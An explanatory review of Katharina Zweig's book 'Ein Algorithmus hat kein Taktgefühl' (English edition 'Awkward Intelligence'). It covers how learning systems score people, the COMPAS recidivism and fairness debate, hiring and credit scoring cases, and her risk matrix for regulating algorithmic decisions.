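# Katharina Zweig's Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl and its English edition, Awkward Intelligence

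## What is the book, and how does it explain a machine's decision?

*Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl* (roughly "An algorithm has no tact") is a popular science book by the German computer scientist Katharina Zweig about software that judges people. The Munich publisher Heyne released it in October 2019, and MIT Press published Noah Harley's English translation, *Awkward Intelligence*, in October 2022.

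Zweig studied biochemistry and then bioinformatics, and she complains in the preface that neither course taught her any statistics or philosophy of science. When the book appeared, she was a professor of computer science at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, where she ran the Algorithm Accountability Lab. She had designed a degree there in socioinformatics, the study of software together with the people who build and use it. She had also co-founded AlgorithmWatch, a non-governmental organisation. From 2018 to 2020 she sat on the German parliament's inquiry commission on artificial intelligence.

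The book has three parts. Part I provides a "toolkit" for the reader. Part II, well over half of the English text, is an ABC of computer science: A for algorithm, B for big data, C for computer intelligence. Zweig (2016) had already made the ABC joke in *Algorithmen und Teilhabe*, a lunchtime talk, by spelling the German *künstliche Intelligenz* with a C. Part III covers how ethics gets into the computer.

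Zweig says she wants to enable lay readers to interfere. She argues that Google and Facebook are far away, but that people can object to the systems bought by institutions close to them, such as an employer, a school, an insurer or a public office. To do that, they need four tools. The Algoscope and the risk matrix are for deciding which systems need scrutiny and how much. The other two, the OMA principle and the long chain of responsibility, concern how a machine's decision comes about, and they are hard to understand without some idea of how a machine learns.

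### Learning from past cases

Zweig writes about algorithmic decision-making systems, which score or classify cases, often people, so that somebody can base a decision on the result. *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann* (2018), a paper she wrote with her doctoral student Tobias Krafft, defines such a system more narrowly as one whose algorithm computes a single value from its input. Experts can write the rules for computing this value by hand. In machine learning, the software derives the rules from past cases with known outcomes and applies them to new cases.

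Her plainest example comes from *Prof. Katharina Zweig*, an interview with the Frankfurt book fair (Frankfurter Buchmesse). Someone gives the program old exam answers, each marked good or bad. The program searches for patterns that appear in the good answers and patterns that appear only in the bad ones, and stores both. It then scores a new answer well or badly depending on which kind of pattern the answer contains more of.

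As an invented example, suppose pupils had to explain why June is warmer than December in Germany. Good answers mention the tilt of the Earth's axis, and bad ones say the Earth moves closer to the sun. A pupil who writes that the Earth is *not* closer to the sun in June, and that the tilt explains the warmth, matches one pattern from the good answers and one from the bad. The "not" makes no difference unless enough earlier answers contained it. Zweig doubts such tutoring software for a related reason, which is that students can get something wrong in too many ways for anyone to collect enough examples. She adds that where right answers are easy to recognise, a simple database is often enough.

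How does the program weigh one pattern against another? Zweig (2018), in a talk at the Karl-Arnold-Stiftung, took her audience through this step with software that predicts reoffending, the family to which the US courts' COMPAS system belongs. People do the first part of the work. They collect records of former offenders and note who reoffended. They decide which facts probably go along with reoffending, such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions, finances or criminal relatives. They also decide that the result should be one number, which rises with the risk. In a simple version the rule is a weighted sum of this form:

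score = w₁ × (earlier convictions) + w₂ × (age) + w₃ × (criminal relatives) + …

The computer finds the weights. It tries one set, scores everybody in the records and checks the ranking against what happened by counting the pairs in which a person who reoffended ranks above one who did not. Then it tries other weights and keeps the set with the best ranking. The weight on age would normally be negative, because younger people reoffend more often. Zweig compares this process to a toddler learning what "hot" means, who first insists that everything be cold, then gets too bold, and settles down after enough feedback. The comparison illustrates the feedback well but the rest less well, since the toddler finds out for himself that steam matters, while the software can only weigh the facts that somebody put into the records.

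Krafft and Zweig describe how the developers then test the finished rule on a new set of offenders, whose later conduct is known to the testers but withheld from the machine. This test matters more than it would for ordinary software, because machine learning mostly comes without a proof that the method finds the right answer. A navigation program solves an exactly defined problem, finding the shortest route from start to destination, and a computer scientist can often prove that its method does so. In a 2020 talk, Zweig said that AI rests mostly on heuristics, which tend to give decent answers but don't guarantee the best one, so only test data can show how good the answers are.

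Somebody sets thresholds to turn scores into decisions. Krafft and Zweig illustrate this with thirty people, ten of whom reoffended. Two thresholds divide the ranking into a high, a medium and a low class. Half of the people in the high class reoffended, so every later person whose score falls in that class gets an individual risk of reoffending of 50 percent. The figure is 30 percent for the medium class and 20 percent for the low class.

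In chapter 1 of the book, Zweig compares this to car insurance. New drivers have no record yet, so they pay according to how people like them have driven. In her 2018 talk she called it *algorithmische Sippenhaftung*, after the practice of punishing people for what their relatives did. A risk of 40 percent means that 40 of 100 people with the same recorded features reoffended, not that this person would reoffend in 40 out of 100 lives. The label is polemical, and any forecast about a stranger does have to rely on data about a group, but the description is right and shows how much depends on which features people chose to record.

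### What the yeast showed

Before Zweig explains how artificial intelligence works, she describes laboratory science. She reasons that AI is supposed to draw conclusions about the world from observations, as the natural sciences have done for centuries. Chapter 2 therefore opens with her diploma thesis, for which she counted more than a thousand yeast colonies in stacks of Petri dishes.

The question came from cancer research. In apoptosis, or programmed cell death, a damaged cell takes itself apart and packs its remains into parcels. This protects a multicellular body because the damaged cell dies instead of multiplying. Yeast is single-celled and cannot get cancer, yet it seemed to have an early form of the process. It was unclear what a single-celled organism would gain from dying this way. The hypothesis was that the parcels feed the dying cell's descendants, which usually live right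 beside it.

To test this, Zweig let yeast multiply until it began to die, boiled down the liquid with the remains in it and added the concentrate to new cultures. She gave a control group nothing. Since any added food would probably help the yeast grow, she gave a third group the same amount of concentrate, prepared the same way from young cells in full growth. She then spread samples on plates and counted what grew.

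Compared with the unfed group, up to eight times as many cells survived with the concentrate from dying yeast, and about three times as many with the concentrate from young yeast. Without the young-yeast group, Zweig would have credited the whole eightfold gain to the dying cells, even though any yeast concentrate gave about a threefold gain. Only the difference between the two gains supports the hypothesis.

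This difference was not conclusive by itself, because the two distributions overlapped. Most plates with the young concentrate had fewer than a thousand colonies and most plates with the old had clearly more, but some plates of both kinds had around a thousand. Zweig uses the overlap to introduce statistical significance, which depends on how easily chance alone could have produced a difference this large. If you throw a die a hundred times, then a hundred times more, one round will probably contain more sixes than the other. Statisticians know how big such differences usually get, and they call a result significant when it goes well beyond that.

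The finding looks solid. *Regulated Cell Death in Fungi, the Role of Metacaspases and Assay Techniques*, a review of the field, gives the same eightfold figure for dried secretions from aged cultures and a much lower effect for secretions from growing ones. However, the gain appeared in week-old cultures that had stopped growing, not in cultures that were still growing, and Zweig's retelling mentions only new cultures. The data therefore don't establish "old yeast feeds young yeast" as a general fact.

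The experiment is a long detour for a book about AI, but it shows that even data as objective as the colonies have to be interpreted. Someone had to think of the third group, decide when to take the samples and settle how large a difference would count. A learning program also requires these decisions, but they are easier to overlook because no scientist is visibly making them.

### The OMA principle

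The first such decision is what the machine should aim for. According to Chapter 1, a computer can optimise a decision only if somebody has made "good" measurable. Philosophers would call the underlying idea of a good decision a morality. Making a vague quality like this measurable is called operationalisation.

Zweig's example is software that assigns children to schools so that their routes are short. This could mean keeping the average route short or ensuring that no child travels longer than some maximum. Zweig only raises the question, but an invented example shows that the two goals can conflict. In it, Lena needs 5 minutes to get to North School and 20 to South School, Tarik needs 20 minutes to North and 30 to South, and each school has one free place. Sending Lena to North and Tarik to South gives an average of 17.5 minutes, but Tarik travels for 30. Swapping them raises the average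 to 20 minutes, but neither child travels longer than 20.

| | Lena | Tarik | Average route | Longest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation 1 | North, 5 min | South, 30 min | 17.5 min | 30 min |
| Allocation 2 | South, 20 min | North, 20 min | 20 min | 20 min |

A program that minimises the average picks allocation 1, while one that minimises the longest route picks allocation 2. Both programs would be working correctly. More data about buses could not settle which allocation the school authority should prefer, because that depends on whether Lena's quarter of an hour outweighs Tarik's ten minutes.

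The answer also depends on what Zweig calls the model of the problem, the information from which the computer works out a route. The model might use ideal travel times or real ones, and it might or might not count the walk to the bus stop. If the times above cover only the bus ride, and Tarik has to walk 15 minutes to the stop for North School, his route there becomes 35 minutes. That is now the longest route in allocation 2, so allocation 1 wins on both measures, even though the authority's idea of fairness hasn't changed.

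The algorithm has to suit both. Imagine a simple one that goes down the class list and gives each child the nearest school with a free place. If Lena comes first, it produces allocation 1. If Tarik comes first, it produces allocation 2. An authority that wanted the lowest maximum would get it or miss it depending on the alphabet. This is the point of the OMA principle: operationalisation, model and algorithm must fit together, or the results will not follow the morality that people started with. (*Oma* is also German for grandma, and Zweig calls the extract from her dying yeast the "Oma concentrate".)

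Zweig (2019) discussed a harder case in *Fragen und Lösungen zur ethischen Digitalisierung*, a talk she gave some months before the book came out. The Austrian employment service AMS was then testing software that sorts unemployed people into three groups by their chances of returning to work. The software's developers had to turn "returning to work" into a number, whereas school routes are already measured in minutes. They chose at least 90 days of unsubsidised employment within seven months. A second, long-term measure required 180 days within 24 months. People with a better than 66 percent chance of meeting the first target go into the top group, people with less than a 25 percent chance of meeting the second go into the bottom group, and everyone else goes into the middle group.

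These definitions are reasonable but have odd consequences. Someone who finds a permanent job after six months fails the first target, while someone who does a total of three months of casual work meets it. Zweig thought the published description of the method was almost exemplary, but among the things she listed as missing was what exactly the whole social process was meant to optimise.

In the same talk, she had her listeners play the learning algorithm. She showed them a chart of criminals and innocent citizens, plotted by their levels of two made-up hormones, "Kriminolin" and "Sanftosan", and asked them to separate the groups with a straight line. Any such line puts someone in the wrong group. Several lines tie for best if wrongly suspecting an innocent person is exactly as bad as missing a criminal, but the best line moves if one error is worse than the other. How a new person, a Frau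 Müller with values of 5.5 and 4.0, is classified depends on the line each listener has drawn. Zweig concluded that society should decide what an AI optimises.

### The long chain of responsibility

Someone should answer for the many choices that go into a system. Zweig's third tool, which she calls the long chain of responsibility, is a diagram of the steps from collecting data to acting on a result. An earlier version in her 2018 talk has seven kinds of step, which the exam marker from above can illustrate.

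Researchers develop an algorithm, a general method for finding patterns, very likely with no exam in mind. Programmers implement it and can introduce bugs. Someone collects data, here old exam answers with their marks. The data include any mistakes the original markers made, just as records of convicted criminals leave out fraudsters nobody has caught and include innocent people in prison. Someone then decides which years and schools to use and whether spelling counts. Someone also chooses how the machine will store what it learns, perhaps as a formula, a decision tree or a neural network. The system then returns a number for a new answer, say 0.4, and somebody has to decide whether that means a fail or a reason to ask a second examiner. Finally, a teacher enters the mark or overrules it.

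Zweig sees people avoiding their responsibility at the end of the chain. Decision-makers have limited attention. Using the software may count as best practice, so ignoring it takes courage, and following it shifts the responsibility to someone else. Some errors are also never discovered. A job applicant whom the system wrongly rejects cannot prove it wrong, because she never gets to do the job.

When a pupil who should have passed fails, the teacher may have relied on the score, the authority on the developers, and the developers on the old marks, while the researchers had never heard of the school. Each of them can plausibly say they did their job properly. Zweig worries that such a long chain spreads responsibility across so many people that it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2022) later took up the problem in *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen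 irren?* ("Who is to blame when algorithms err?") and still found open questions and gaps in the research on responsibility inside organisations that use such software.

Zweig also uses the diagram to invite lay readers into the debate. In the book's version, she marks only two steps with a gearwheel to show that they need technical knowledge. At the others, she writes, common sense is enough and public debate is necessary. Two seems low. On the 2018 list, developing an algorithm, implementing it and choosing a method all appear to need some training, and it takes a little statistics to notice that a dataset has too few people from a minority. Her invitation can still stand, because it depends only on the weaker claim that every step also contains a question that isn't technical. For example, a parent can have a view on whether spelling should count in a geography exam without knowing what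 a neural network is.

### Why Zweig calls it tinkering

Companies often present such systems as a way to get the truth out of data. Zweig quotes a firm that sells software for predicting employees' performance and wants to replace feelings in hiring with a "data-driven approach". She instead compares building these systems to the work of Disney's crackpot inventor Gyro Gearloose, called Daniel Düsentrieb in German. She describes the process as fiddling about, and writes that the resulting machine is adjustable in many places and held together only with string in some.

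Her reasons are mostly those already given. People choose the data, the features, the measure of success and the thresholds, and different choices would yield a different rule from the same records. She adds that developers turn to machine learning where no simple rule exists, so the software looks for patterns in very noisy data. The patterns it finds are statistical, and in her 2018 talk she told listeners to expect probabilities, not truths.

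She also argues that so many engineers believe otherwise because they never learned, as she at first had not, that they are only handling models and can never reach final certainty. That may well be right, but the preface supports it with her own student years, a line from a textbook and an advertisement, which is little evidence for a claim about a whole profession.

"Tinkering" involves choices, but it isn't arbitrary. The yeast experiment also involved many choices, and it still produced a finding because the third group and the significance test could have proved the hypothesis wrong. A learning system can be checked in a similar way when what it predicts is directly measurable. Krafft and Zweig could assess COMPAS without seeing its code because public data recorded both the predictions and what the defendants went on to do. They found no comparable standard for Google's search results,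 since nobody can say what the right results in the right order would have been, so they settled for measuring how much the results differed between users.

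## What do its cases from courts, hiring and credit scoring show?

COMPAS is the book's main case. Chapter 1 opens with Zweig and Krafft stunned by their own results on it. The US company Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, designed the system in 1998. The two relevant scales measure the risk of any new offence and the risk of a new violent one. Each gives a defendant a score from 1 to 10, which the company labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10).

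American authorities have used such scores for different purposes. The newsroom ProPublica, in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, analysed data from Broward County in Florida, which it says used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Krafft, in *Qualitätsmaße algorithmischer Entscheidungssysteme in der Kriminalprognostik*, reports that Wisconsin was using COMPAS at every stage of the criminal process in 2018. Zweig and Krafft, in *Fairness und Qualität algorithmischer Entscheidungen*, add that some states use this kind of software after release, to give scarce therapy places to the people at highest risk. A wrong "high" score can keep a defendant in jail before trial, but after release it may only get him therapy he didn't need. How good the predictions have to be therefore depends on what happens to the people with high scores.

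### What COMPAS asks

The software receives a person's age and sex, the number of earlier arrests and the kinds of offence. Answers to a questionnaire bring the total to 137 features, including whether the person's parents or siblings have committed crimes and whether the parents divorced early.

Zweig thinks the comparison with car insurance fails for these family questions. An insurer also begins by treating new drivers like the people they resemble. But everyone who gets a licence at 18 starts with the same rating, and after that only their own driving changes it. A defendant isn't responsible for his parents' divorce and can't change it.

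The formula is secret, so nobody outside the company knows how heavily the family questions count. ProPublica could only infer from the scores which factors mattered. It found that age predicted a medium or high score better than any other factor it examined. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get such a score for general reoffending, even after ProPublica adjusted for criminal record, race, sex and later offences.

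### How often the warning came true

Zweig reports that slightly more than 70 percent of people in the highest risk category for general reoffending did reoffend. In the highest risk category for violence, only about 25 percent committed a new violent crime.

In the preface she describes this as up to 75 percent misjudgements. She explains in the next sentence that she is counting only flagged people, but a reader could easily come away thinking that COMPAS gets three out of four defendants wrong. ProPublica's table for violent crime shows how different the two claims are. It covers 6,454 people, and ProPublica counted every medium or high score as a flag:

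| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New violent crime | 389 | 347 | 736 |
| No new violent crime | 1,597 | 4,121 | 5,718 |
| Total | 1,986 | 4,468 | 6,454 |

Here 1,597 of the software's 1,986 flags (80 percent) were wrong. But of everyone assessed, it misjudged 30 percent, or 1,944 people (1,597 it wrongly flagged and 347 it failed to flag).

Precision is the share of flagged people who go on to offend. It means little without the base rate, the share of all assessed people who go on to offend, because flagging defendants at random would on average give a precision equal to the base rate. Krafft compared the two for a judge who knows roughly how many defendants in the district reoffend and flags that many from the top of the ranking. His results and ProPublica's follow.

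| Prediction | Analysis | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new offence | ProPublica | 45% | 61% |
| Any new offence | Krafft | 36% | 53% |
| Violent offence | ProPublica | 11% | 20% |
| Violent offence | Krafft | 8% | 20% |

The base rates differ although both analyses start from the same Florida records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces ProPublica's higher figure to a processing error. ProPublica dropped people it had observed for less than two years unless they had already reoffended, so its sample contained too many reoffenders. With the same cut-off for everyone, the general base rate is about 36 percent, as in Krafft's analysis. The error may also have inflated Zweig's figure of over 70 percent. In a different calculation that allows for how long it observed each person, ProPublica found that 61 percent of men and 48 percent of women with scores of 8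 to 10 reoffended within two years.

Zweig writes that guessing from the general rates of reoffending would have been only slightly worse than COMPAS. Penguin's blurb for the English edition goes further and wrongly calls the software "no better than simple guesswork". In both analyses, 100 people flagged for general reoffending include 16 or 17 more reoffenders than 100 people picked at random would. For violent crime, the gain is 8 to 12 people, which roughly doubles the number found. Zweig's "slightly" is defensible as a judgement about whether such a gain is enough for a court, but it understates the size of the improvement.

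By one measure, overall accuracy, a very crude guess beats COMPAS. If a judge had predicted that nobody in ProPublica's table would commit a violent crime, he would have been correct for 89 percent of the people, compared with 70 percent for COMPAS, but he would have missed all 736 violent offenders. When an outcome is rare, a system can achieve high overall accuracy by never predicting it.

### The advertised 70 percent

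Zweig also reports that the vendor advertises that about 70 percent of the software's decisions are correct. In a paper with Krafft, she shows that the number is actually the ROC AUC, the share of pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender that the software ranks in the right order. A coin toss would reach 50 percent. In the studies the company cites, COMPAS scores between 68 and 71 percent for general reoffending.

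A ranking can do well on this measure and still produce a poor list of suspects. In an example by Krafft and Zweig, 10 of 100 people reoffend, and the software ranks them in places 4, 5, 19, 20, 21, 35, 36, 59, 60 and 66. Pairing each of the 10 with each of the 90 others makes 900 pairs. The reoffender in fourth place has three non-reoffenders above him, so three of his pairs are in the wrong order. The one in fifth place also has three, and the one in nineteenth place has 16. For all ten reoffenders, the wrong pairs add up to 270, so 630 of the 900, or 70 percent, are in the right order. Yet only two of the top ten people reoffend, so a judge who flags all ten also flags eight who do not.

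Krafft and Zweig think the AUC, a measure based on pairs, makes sense when an employer has to choose one of two job applicants. But judges decide about each defendant separately, so they need to know how many people above the threshold will reoffend. In her 2018 talk, Zweig compared using the AUC for courts to buying a hunting dog to herd sheep.

Krafft calculated that the AUC and the precision at the top of a ranking can differ by as much as 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an extreme case he gives, software assigns every future reoffender a 10 percent risk and everyone else 9 percent. Its AUC is perfect, but a judge who read the percentages would have no reason to treat the two groups differently.

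The criticism is sound, and it also applies to chapter 1, where the phrase "70 percent of decisions" encourages the misreading that Krafft and Zweig complain about. But the AUC is better than precision for comparing tools across places with different crime rates, because precision falls when offences are rarer, even if the software separates people equally well. A court needs both numbers, and the vendor was advertising only the AUC, which made the software look better.

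### Could people do better?

Even a weak tool might be worth having if the alternative is worse. Zweig mentions that laypeople can predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS. In the best-known experiment on this, from 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed people recruited online short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from the Florida data, giving each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record. Each participant judged 50 defendants and learned after every answer whether it was right. The majority answer for each defendant was right 67 percent of the time, against 65 percent for COMPAS. A formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS with its 137 features.

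The simple formula's result may matter more than the laypeople's. If two facts are enough to match COMPAS, its questions about siblings and divorce can't add much accuracy and are hard to justify.

The result for laypeople was less robust. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and got nearly the same result under the same conditions. But the participants did clearly worse than algorithms without being told after each case whether they had been right, and algorithms also outperformed them when both had more information about each defendant. These conditions are closer to a courtroom, since judges seldom learn quickly how their predictions turned out. One expert quoted in Science Media Center's *Genauigkeit von Algorithmen bei Vorhersage für Risiko von Rückfallkriminalität* pointed out that the participants were laypeople, not trained judges, and suggested that judges could practise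 on historical cases with immediate feedback, since feedback had reduced the errors.

Krafft describes an accidental test of professional judgement from 1966, when the state of New York had to release Johnnie Baxstrom and 967 other offenders whom the authorities considered dangerous. After four years, 14.2 percent had reoffended, and only 2.5 percent had committed a serious violent crime. These people differed from the Florida defendants in too many ways for a direct comparison with COMPAS's 20 or 25 percent, but the case shows that professionals were raising false alarms on this scale before software was.

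Human failings were also why many people wanted such tools. The American Civil Liberties Union called for them in 2011, hoping they would make decisions more objective and transparent. Zweig takes this hope seriously. By her figures, Black people in the United States are about six times as likely as white people to be in prison.

### Two meanings of "fair"

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS treated Black and white defendants differently. The argument that followed concerned the meaning of "fair" more than the numbers:

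| General reoffending, medium and high scores flagged | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica looked at the first two rows. A Black defendant who did not reoffend was almost twice as likely as a white one to have been wrongly flagged as a risk. The vendor answered that the third row mattered, because the software is fair if a score means the same risk regardless of who receives it. COMPAS roughly met this standard. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) formally states the vendor's condition that the probability of reoffending, given a high-risk label, must not depend on the group.

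Zweig and Krafft use two invented groups to explain the problem with demanding both. Of 105 blue people, 45 reoffend (43 percent), and of 135 yellow people, 45 reoffend (33 percent). The software should sort people into a high-risk and a low-risk class so that, within each class, blue and yellow people reoffend at about the same rate. Suppose it fills the high-risk class in batches of six, each with five people who reoffend and one who does not. It has to move six batches of blue people before the reoffending rate among the remaining blue people drops to about 22 percent. For the yellow people, who started with a lower rate, four batches are enough.

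The reoffending rate in each class is now the same for both groups, about 83 percent in the high-risk class and about 22 percent in the low-risk class. But the six blue batches contain six innocent people out of 60, or 10 percent, while the four yellow batches contain four out of 90, or 4.4 percent. More of the false alarms fall on the blue group, although the software treated every batch alike.

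This follows from how the quantities depend on one another. If b is a group's base rate, p the precision and c the share of reoffenders whom the software catches, then

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − p)/p × c

The false positive rate is 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.67, or 10 percent, for the blue group and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.44, or 4.4 percent, for the yellow group. If precision is equal, a group with a higher base rate can have the same false positive rate only if the software misses a larger share of its reoffenders. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues proved that the two kinds of fairness are incompatible in most cases when base rates differ. Base rates differ in ProPublica's data, where 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants reoffended.

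Zweig and Krafft conclude that society has to choose between the measures, and that if it insists on both, it must ask whether software should be used there at all. They are right about the choice, but their point about software is incomplete because the formula also applies to human decisions. A human judge whose warnings were equally reliable for both groups would produce the same imbalance, and removing the software would only make that imbalance harder to see.

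The base rates are also questionable. ProPublica counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested again and booked into jail, so the data record what the police noticed. If the police watch one group more closely, that group's measured base rate rises even if its behaviour is the same. A score can then predict arrests equally reliably for both groups and still be unfair as a prediction of crime.

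### Hiring

The preface and chapter 1 mention hiring only in passing, as something that vendors promise to make free of feeling. In her interview with the book fair, Zweig mentioned "a major online retailer's rating system" as one of several that had proved unsatisfactory. She doesn't name the retailer, but the description fits Amazon's recruiting tool. According to *Inside the black box*, published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, Amazon trained the tool on ten years of past résumés, most of them from men. The software learned to associate being male with success and marked down résumés that contained the word "women", and Amazon dropped the project.

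COMPAS and the Amazon tool failed in different ways. COMPAS was often wrong about whether defendants would reoffend. Amazon's tool learned from the company's earlier hiring choices, so it could match them perfectly and still pick the wrong people.

Algorithm Accountability Lab (2019), in slides from a talk by Zweig, argues that hiding an applicant's sex from the software doesn't prevent discrimination by itself, and that protected information can even be needed for better decisions. The slides plot men and women by expertise and years out of work. To take an invented case, suppose that men who have been out of work for three years tend to do badly in a job, while women with the same gap do well, because most of them spent it raising children. Software that is given the applicant's sex can learn this difference, but without that information it will learn one penalty for everybody and underrate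 good female candidates.

COMPAS is a real example of the same problem. High-scoring women in Florida reoffended less often than high-scoring men, so the same score overstated the women's risk. The vendor offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

*Inside the black box* describes gender bias on recruitment platforms as persistent in 2025, including in systems that filter out applicants whose employment gaps came from caring for relatives. Much of the research it cites is from 2024 or earlier, so the paper is good evidence that Amazon's case wasn't isolated, but weaker evidence of how common the fault is in the newest products.

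### Credit scoring

In a handout, Zweig's Algorithm Accountability Lab names Schufa, Germany's main credit bureau, and car insurance as existing systems that score people, and says that both their benefit to society and their criteria are clear. The lab instead sees the real problem in systems that learn from data how to decide about people. Zweig and Krafft call Schufa's score a simple one. They illustrate the basic reasoning behind credit forecasts with an invented rule: if most applicants with a permanent job and at least 3,000 euros a month have repaid a loan of 200,000 euros, a new applicant like them has good prospects.

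Who is harmed by an error also differs. A lender that wrongly trusts someone loses money, so it has its own reason to want good predictions. But if it wrongly refuses someone, that person bears the loss and the lender may never find out. Zweig and Krafft ask whether banks should spread opportunities widely or simply operate as profitably as possible.

The claim that the criteria are clear has held up less well. In a case that the EU Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a loan after receiving a Schufa score. Schufa told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. EU data protection law allows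 such decisions only under certain exceptions. The ruling addresses a gap one would expect from Zweig's long chain of responsibility, in which the scorer says the lender made the decision and the lender says it relied on the score.

In February 2025 the court decided an Austrian case about what such companies have to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit too poor. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the secret against the customer's right to know.

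## Where does the book say humans must keep deciding?

Most software makes no decisions about people, and Zweig doesn't think most of it needs close scrutiny. She uses a filter called the Algoscope to identify the systems that do. In chapter 1, she limits these to systems that decide about people or about resources that affect people, and systems whose decisions change people's chances of taking part in society.

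The filter excludes machines that blow defective screws off a production line or drop fertiliser on exactly the right spot in a field. It covers self-driving cars, because they can have accidents, and medical systems, especially those that decide on therapies and less so those that recommend over-the-counter products.

The screw example is less clear than it looks, because a faulty screw that the machine misses may end up in somebody's brakes. Zweig includes image recognition once a manufacturer builds it into a self-driving car, and the same reasoning would include the screw sorter at a brake factory. In her May 2019 talk, she said only that decisions about objects are *generally* not critical. The Algoscope is best read as a rule of thumb, and it matters little if it misses the brakes, since product safety law covers them anyway.

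### Why not inspect everything?

In 2013 Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier proposed what Zweig describes as a general "Algorithmen-TÜV", named after the German bodies that inspect cars. She thinks this is neither sensible nor necessary, partly because so few algorithms matter ethically. In *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, a study for the federation of German consumer organisations, Krafft and Zweig (2019) add that monitoring every algorithm would tie up resources and hold back innovation.

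Their main objection is that nobody can assess such software without considering its setting. The same recommendation system can pick adverts for clothes or for medical treatments. A bad suggestion for a shirt does little harm, but an advert for an untested therapy can do a vulnerable person a lot of harm. Sometimes only the audience differs. Toddlers, unlike adults, can't click away from the next video that YouTube plays automatically. The writer James Bridle suspected that some channels were exploiting this with videos that a computer had stitched together from successful ones.

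Narayanan (2025) similarly argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely related to what happens to people, so one has to examine the organisation that uses it and the politics around it. This is a good reason not to certify an algorithm once and for all, but it isn't an argument against inspecting a particular use, such as one hospital's triage software, before it starts.

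### The risk matrix

The risk matrix is for deciding how much control a system needs once it has passed the filter. Its two axes are the harm that wrong decisions can do and people's ability to defend themselves against those decisions.

Krafft and Zweig add up the harm to individuals, then add any further harm to society, which can exceed the sum of the individual harms. For example, automatic upload filters may deprive the public of an open forum even if each user loses only a comment. Such estimates can easily be wrong. A survey found that 35 percent of Ryanair customers who would not pay extra for seats sat apart from their group, compared with 18 percent across airlines. This seemed merely annoying until a Royal Aeronautical Society study found that separated families move towards each other in an evacuation, which can slow everyone's escape.

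Krafft and Zweig's other axis is whether a person can get a second assessment, either from a competitor with different software or from a human. Some German states process tax returns automatically. Taxpayers there can't switch tax offices, but they can object and have an official look at the case. Zweig's slides from May 2019 mention only the number of providers and the ease of switching, which is too narrow. If ten employers buy the same hiring software, an applicant rejected by all ten has received the same assessment each time, probably without knowing it.

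The two axes together give five classes. The controls accumulate, so a class 3 system must also meet the requirements of classes 1 and 2.

| Class | Example | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Personalised clothing adverts | None in advance, but an investigation if somebody suspects harm |
| 1 | Google's search, while it barely personalises results | The operator names the learning method and quality measure, explains who makes the final decision, and lets outsiders compare inputs with outputs |
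| 2 | Personalised job adverts | The operator discloses which data it uses and lets inspectors recalculate its quality figures |
| 3 | Personalised election adverts | Inspectors get the training data and can retrace the learning process, and the operator may use only explainable methods |
| 4 | China's planned citizen score | No learning systems, or only with a provable benefit that outweighs the risk |

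An online clothes shop and a job portal that use the same kind of recommendation system show how the placement works. If the shop suggests the wrong jacket, the customer ignores it or goes elsewhere. The harm is low and a second opinion is easy to get, so the shop is in class 0. If somebody suspects that the shop shows one group more expensive goods, an investigator can compare the average prices and test whether chance explains the difference. If it doesn't, the shop may move up a class.

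If a job portal doesn't show an opening to a 58-year-old engineer, she loses the chance to apply. She could look at another portal, but she doesn't know that she missed anything. Krafft and Zweig put such portals in class 2, mainly because of possible age discrimination. The portal would have to disclose the features it uses, so that inspectors could also look for seemingly harmless features that act as proxies for forbidden ones. For instance, a drugstore order history reveals a customer's sex. Krafft and Zweig checked the German portal StepStone and found that it had published neither its data nor its quality measure.

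Class 3 severely limits which methods can be used. Linear and logistic regression and single decision trees count as explainable if the data are simple enough, but neural networks did not count in 2019. Publishing the code isn't enough. When France released its tax software in 2017, it had more than 17,000 variables, was written in a custom language and came without the program needed to run it. Outsiders couldn't test the software until hackathon participants supplied that program.

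Class 4 is the least developed. Krafft and Zweig say that society has to decide which systems belong there and may need new democratic procedures to do so. They admit that the Chinese government would rate the harm of the citizen score much lower than they do, and suggest workshops in which everyone involved works towards agreement. Workshops may help a consumer agency and a start-up agree, but they won't restrain a government that wants the score. The example is also out of date, because Krafft and Zweig expected a single national score from 2020, whereas China has ended up with blacklists, company ratings and local pilot schemes.

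### Why refuse some judgments altogether?

Chapter 10 is titled "Who Wants Machines Making Decisions About People, Anyway?" Zweig also explained her reluctance in the preface, in her talks and in an interview, and the argument below comes from those. Some of her reasons are technical and others are social, and better technology could remove only the technical ones.

The preface praises computers for beating world champions at chess and Go and for spotting half-hidden cyclists in camera images. A Go program can play millions of games, each with a clear winner. Decisions about people seldom have so many comparable cases or such clear results. Zweig told Frankfurter Buchmesse that developers had vastly underestimated the complexity of human decisions in uncertain situations, and that machine learning was "not adequate" for them. But she accepted that software can take over the search for precedents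 from young American lawyers. A lawyer can check whether the cases it finds fit by reading them, which isn't possible with a prediction about a stranger.

Often there is no feedback on errors either, since an employer never sees rejected applicants at work. Retraining the software on the employer's own records therefore won't correct a bad rule.

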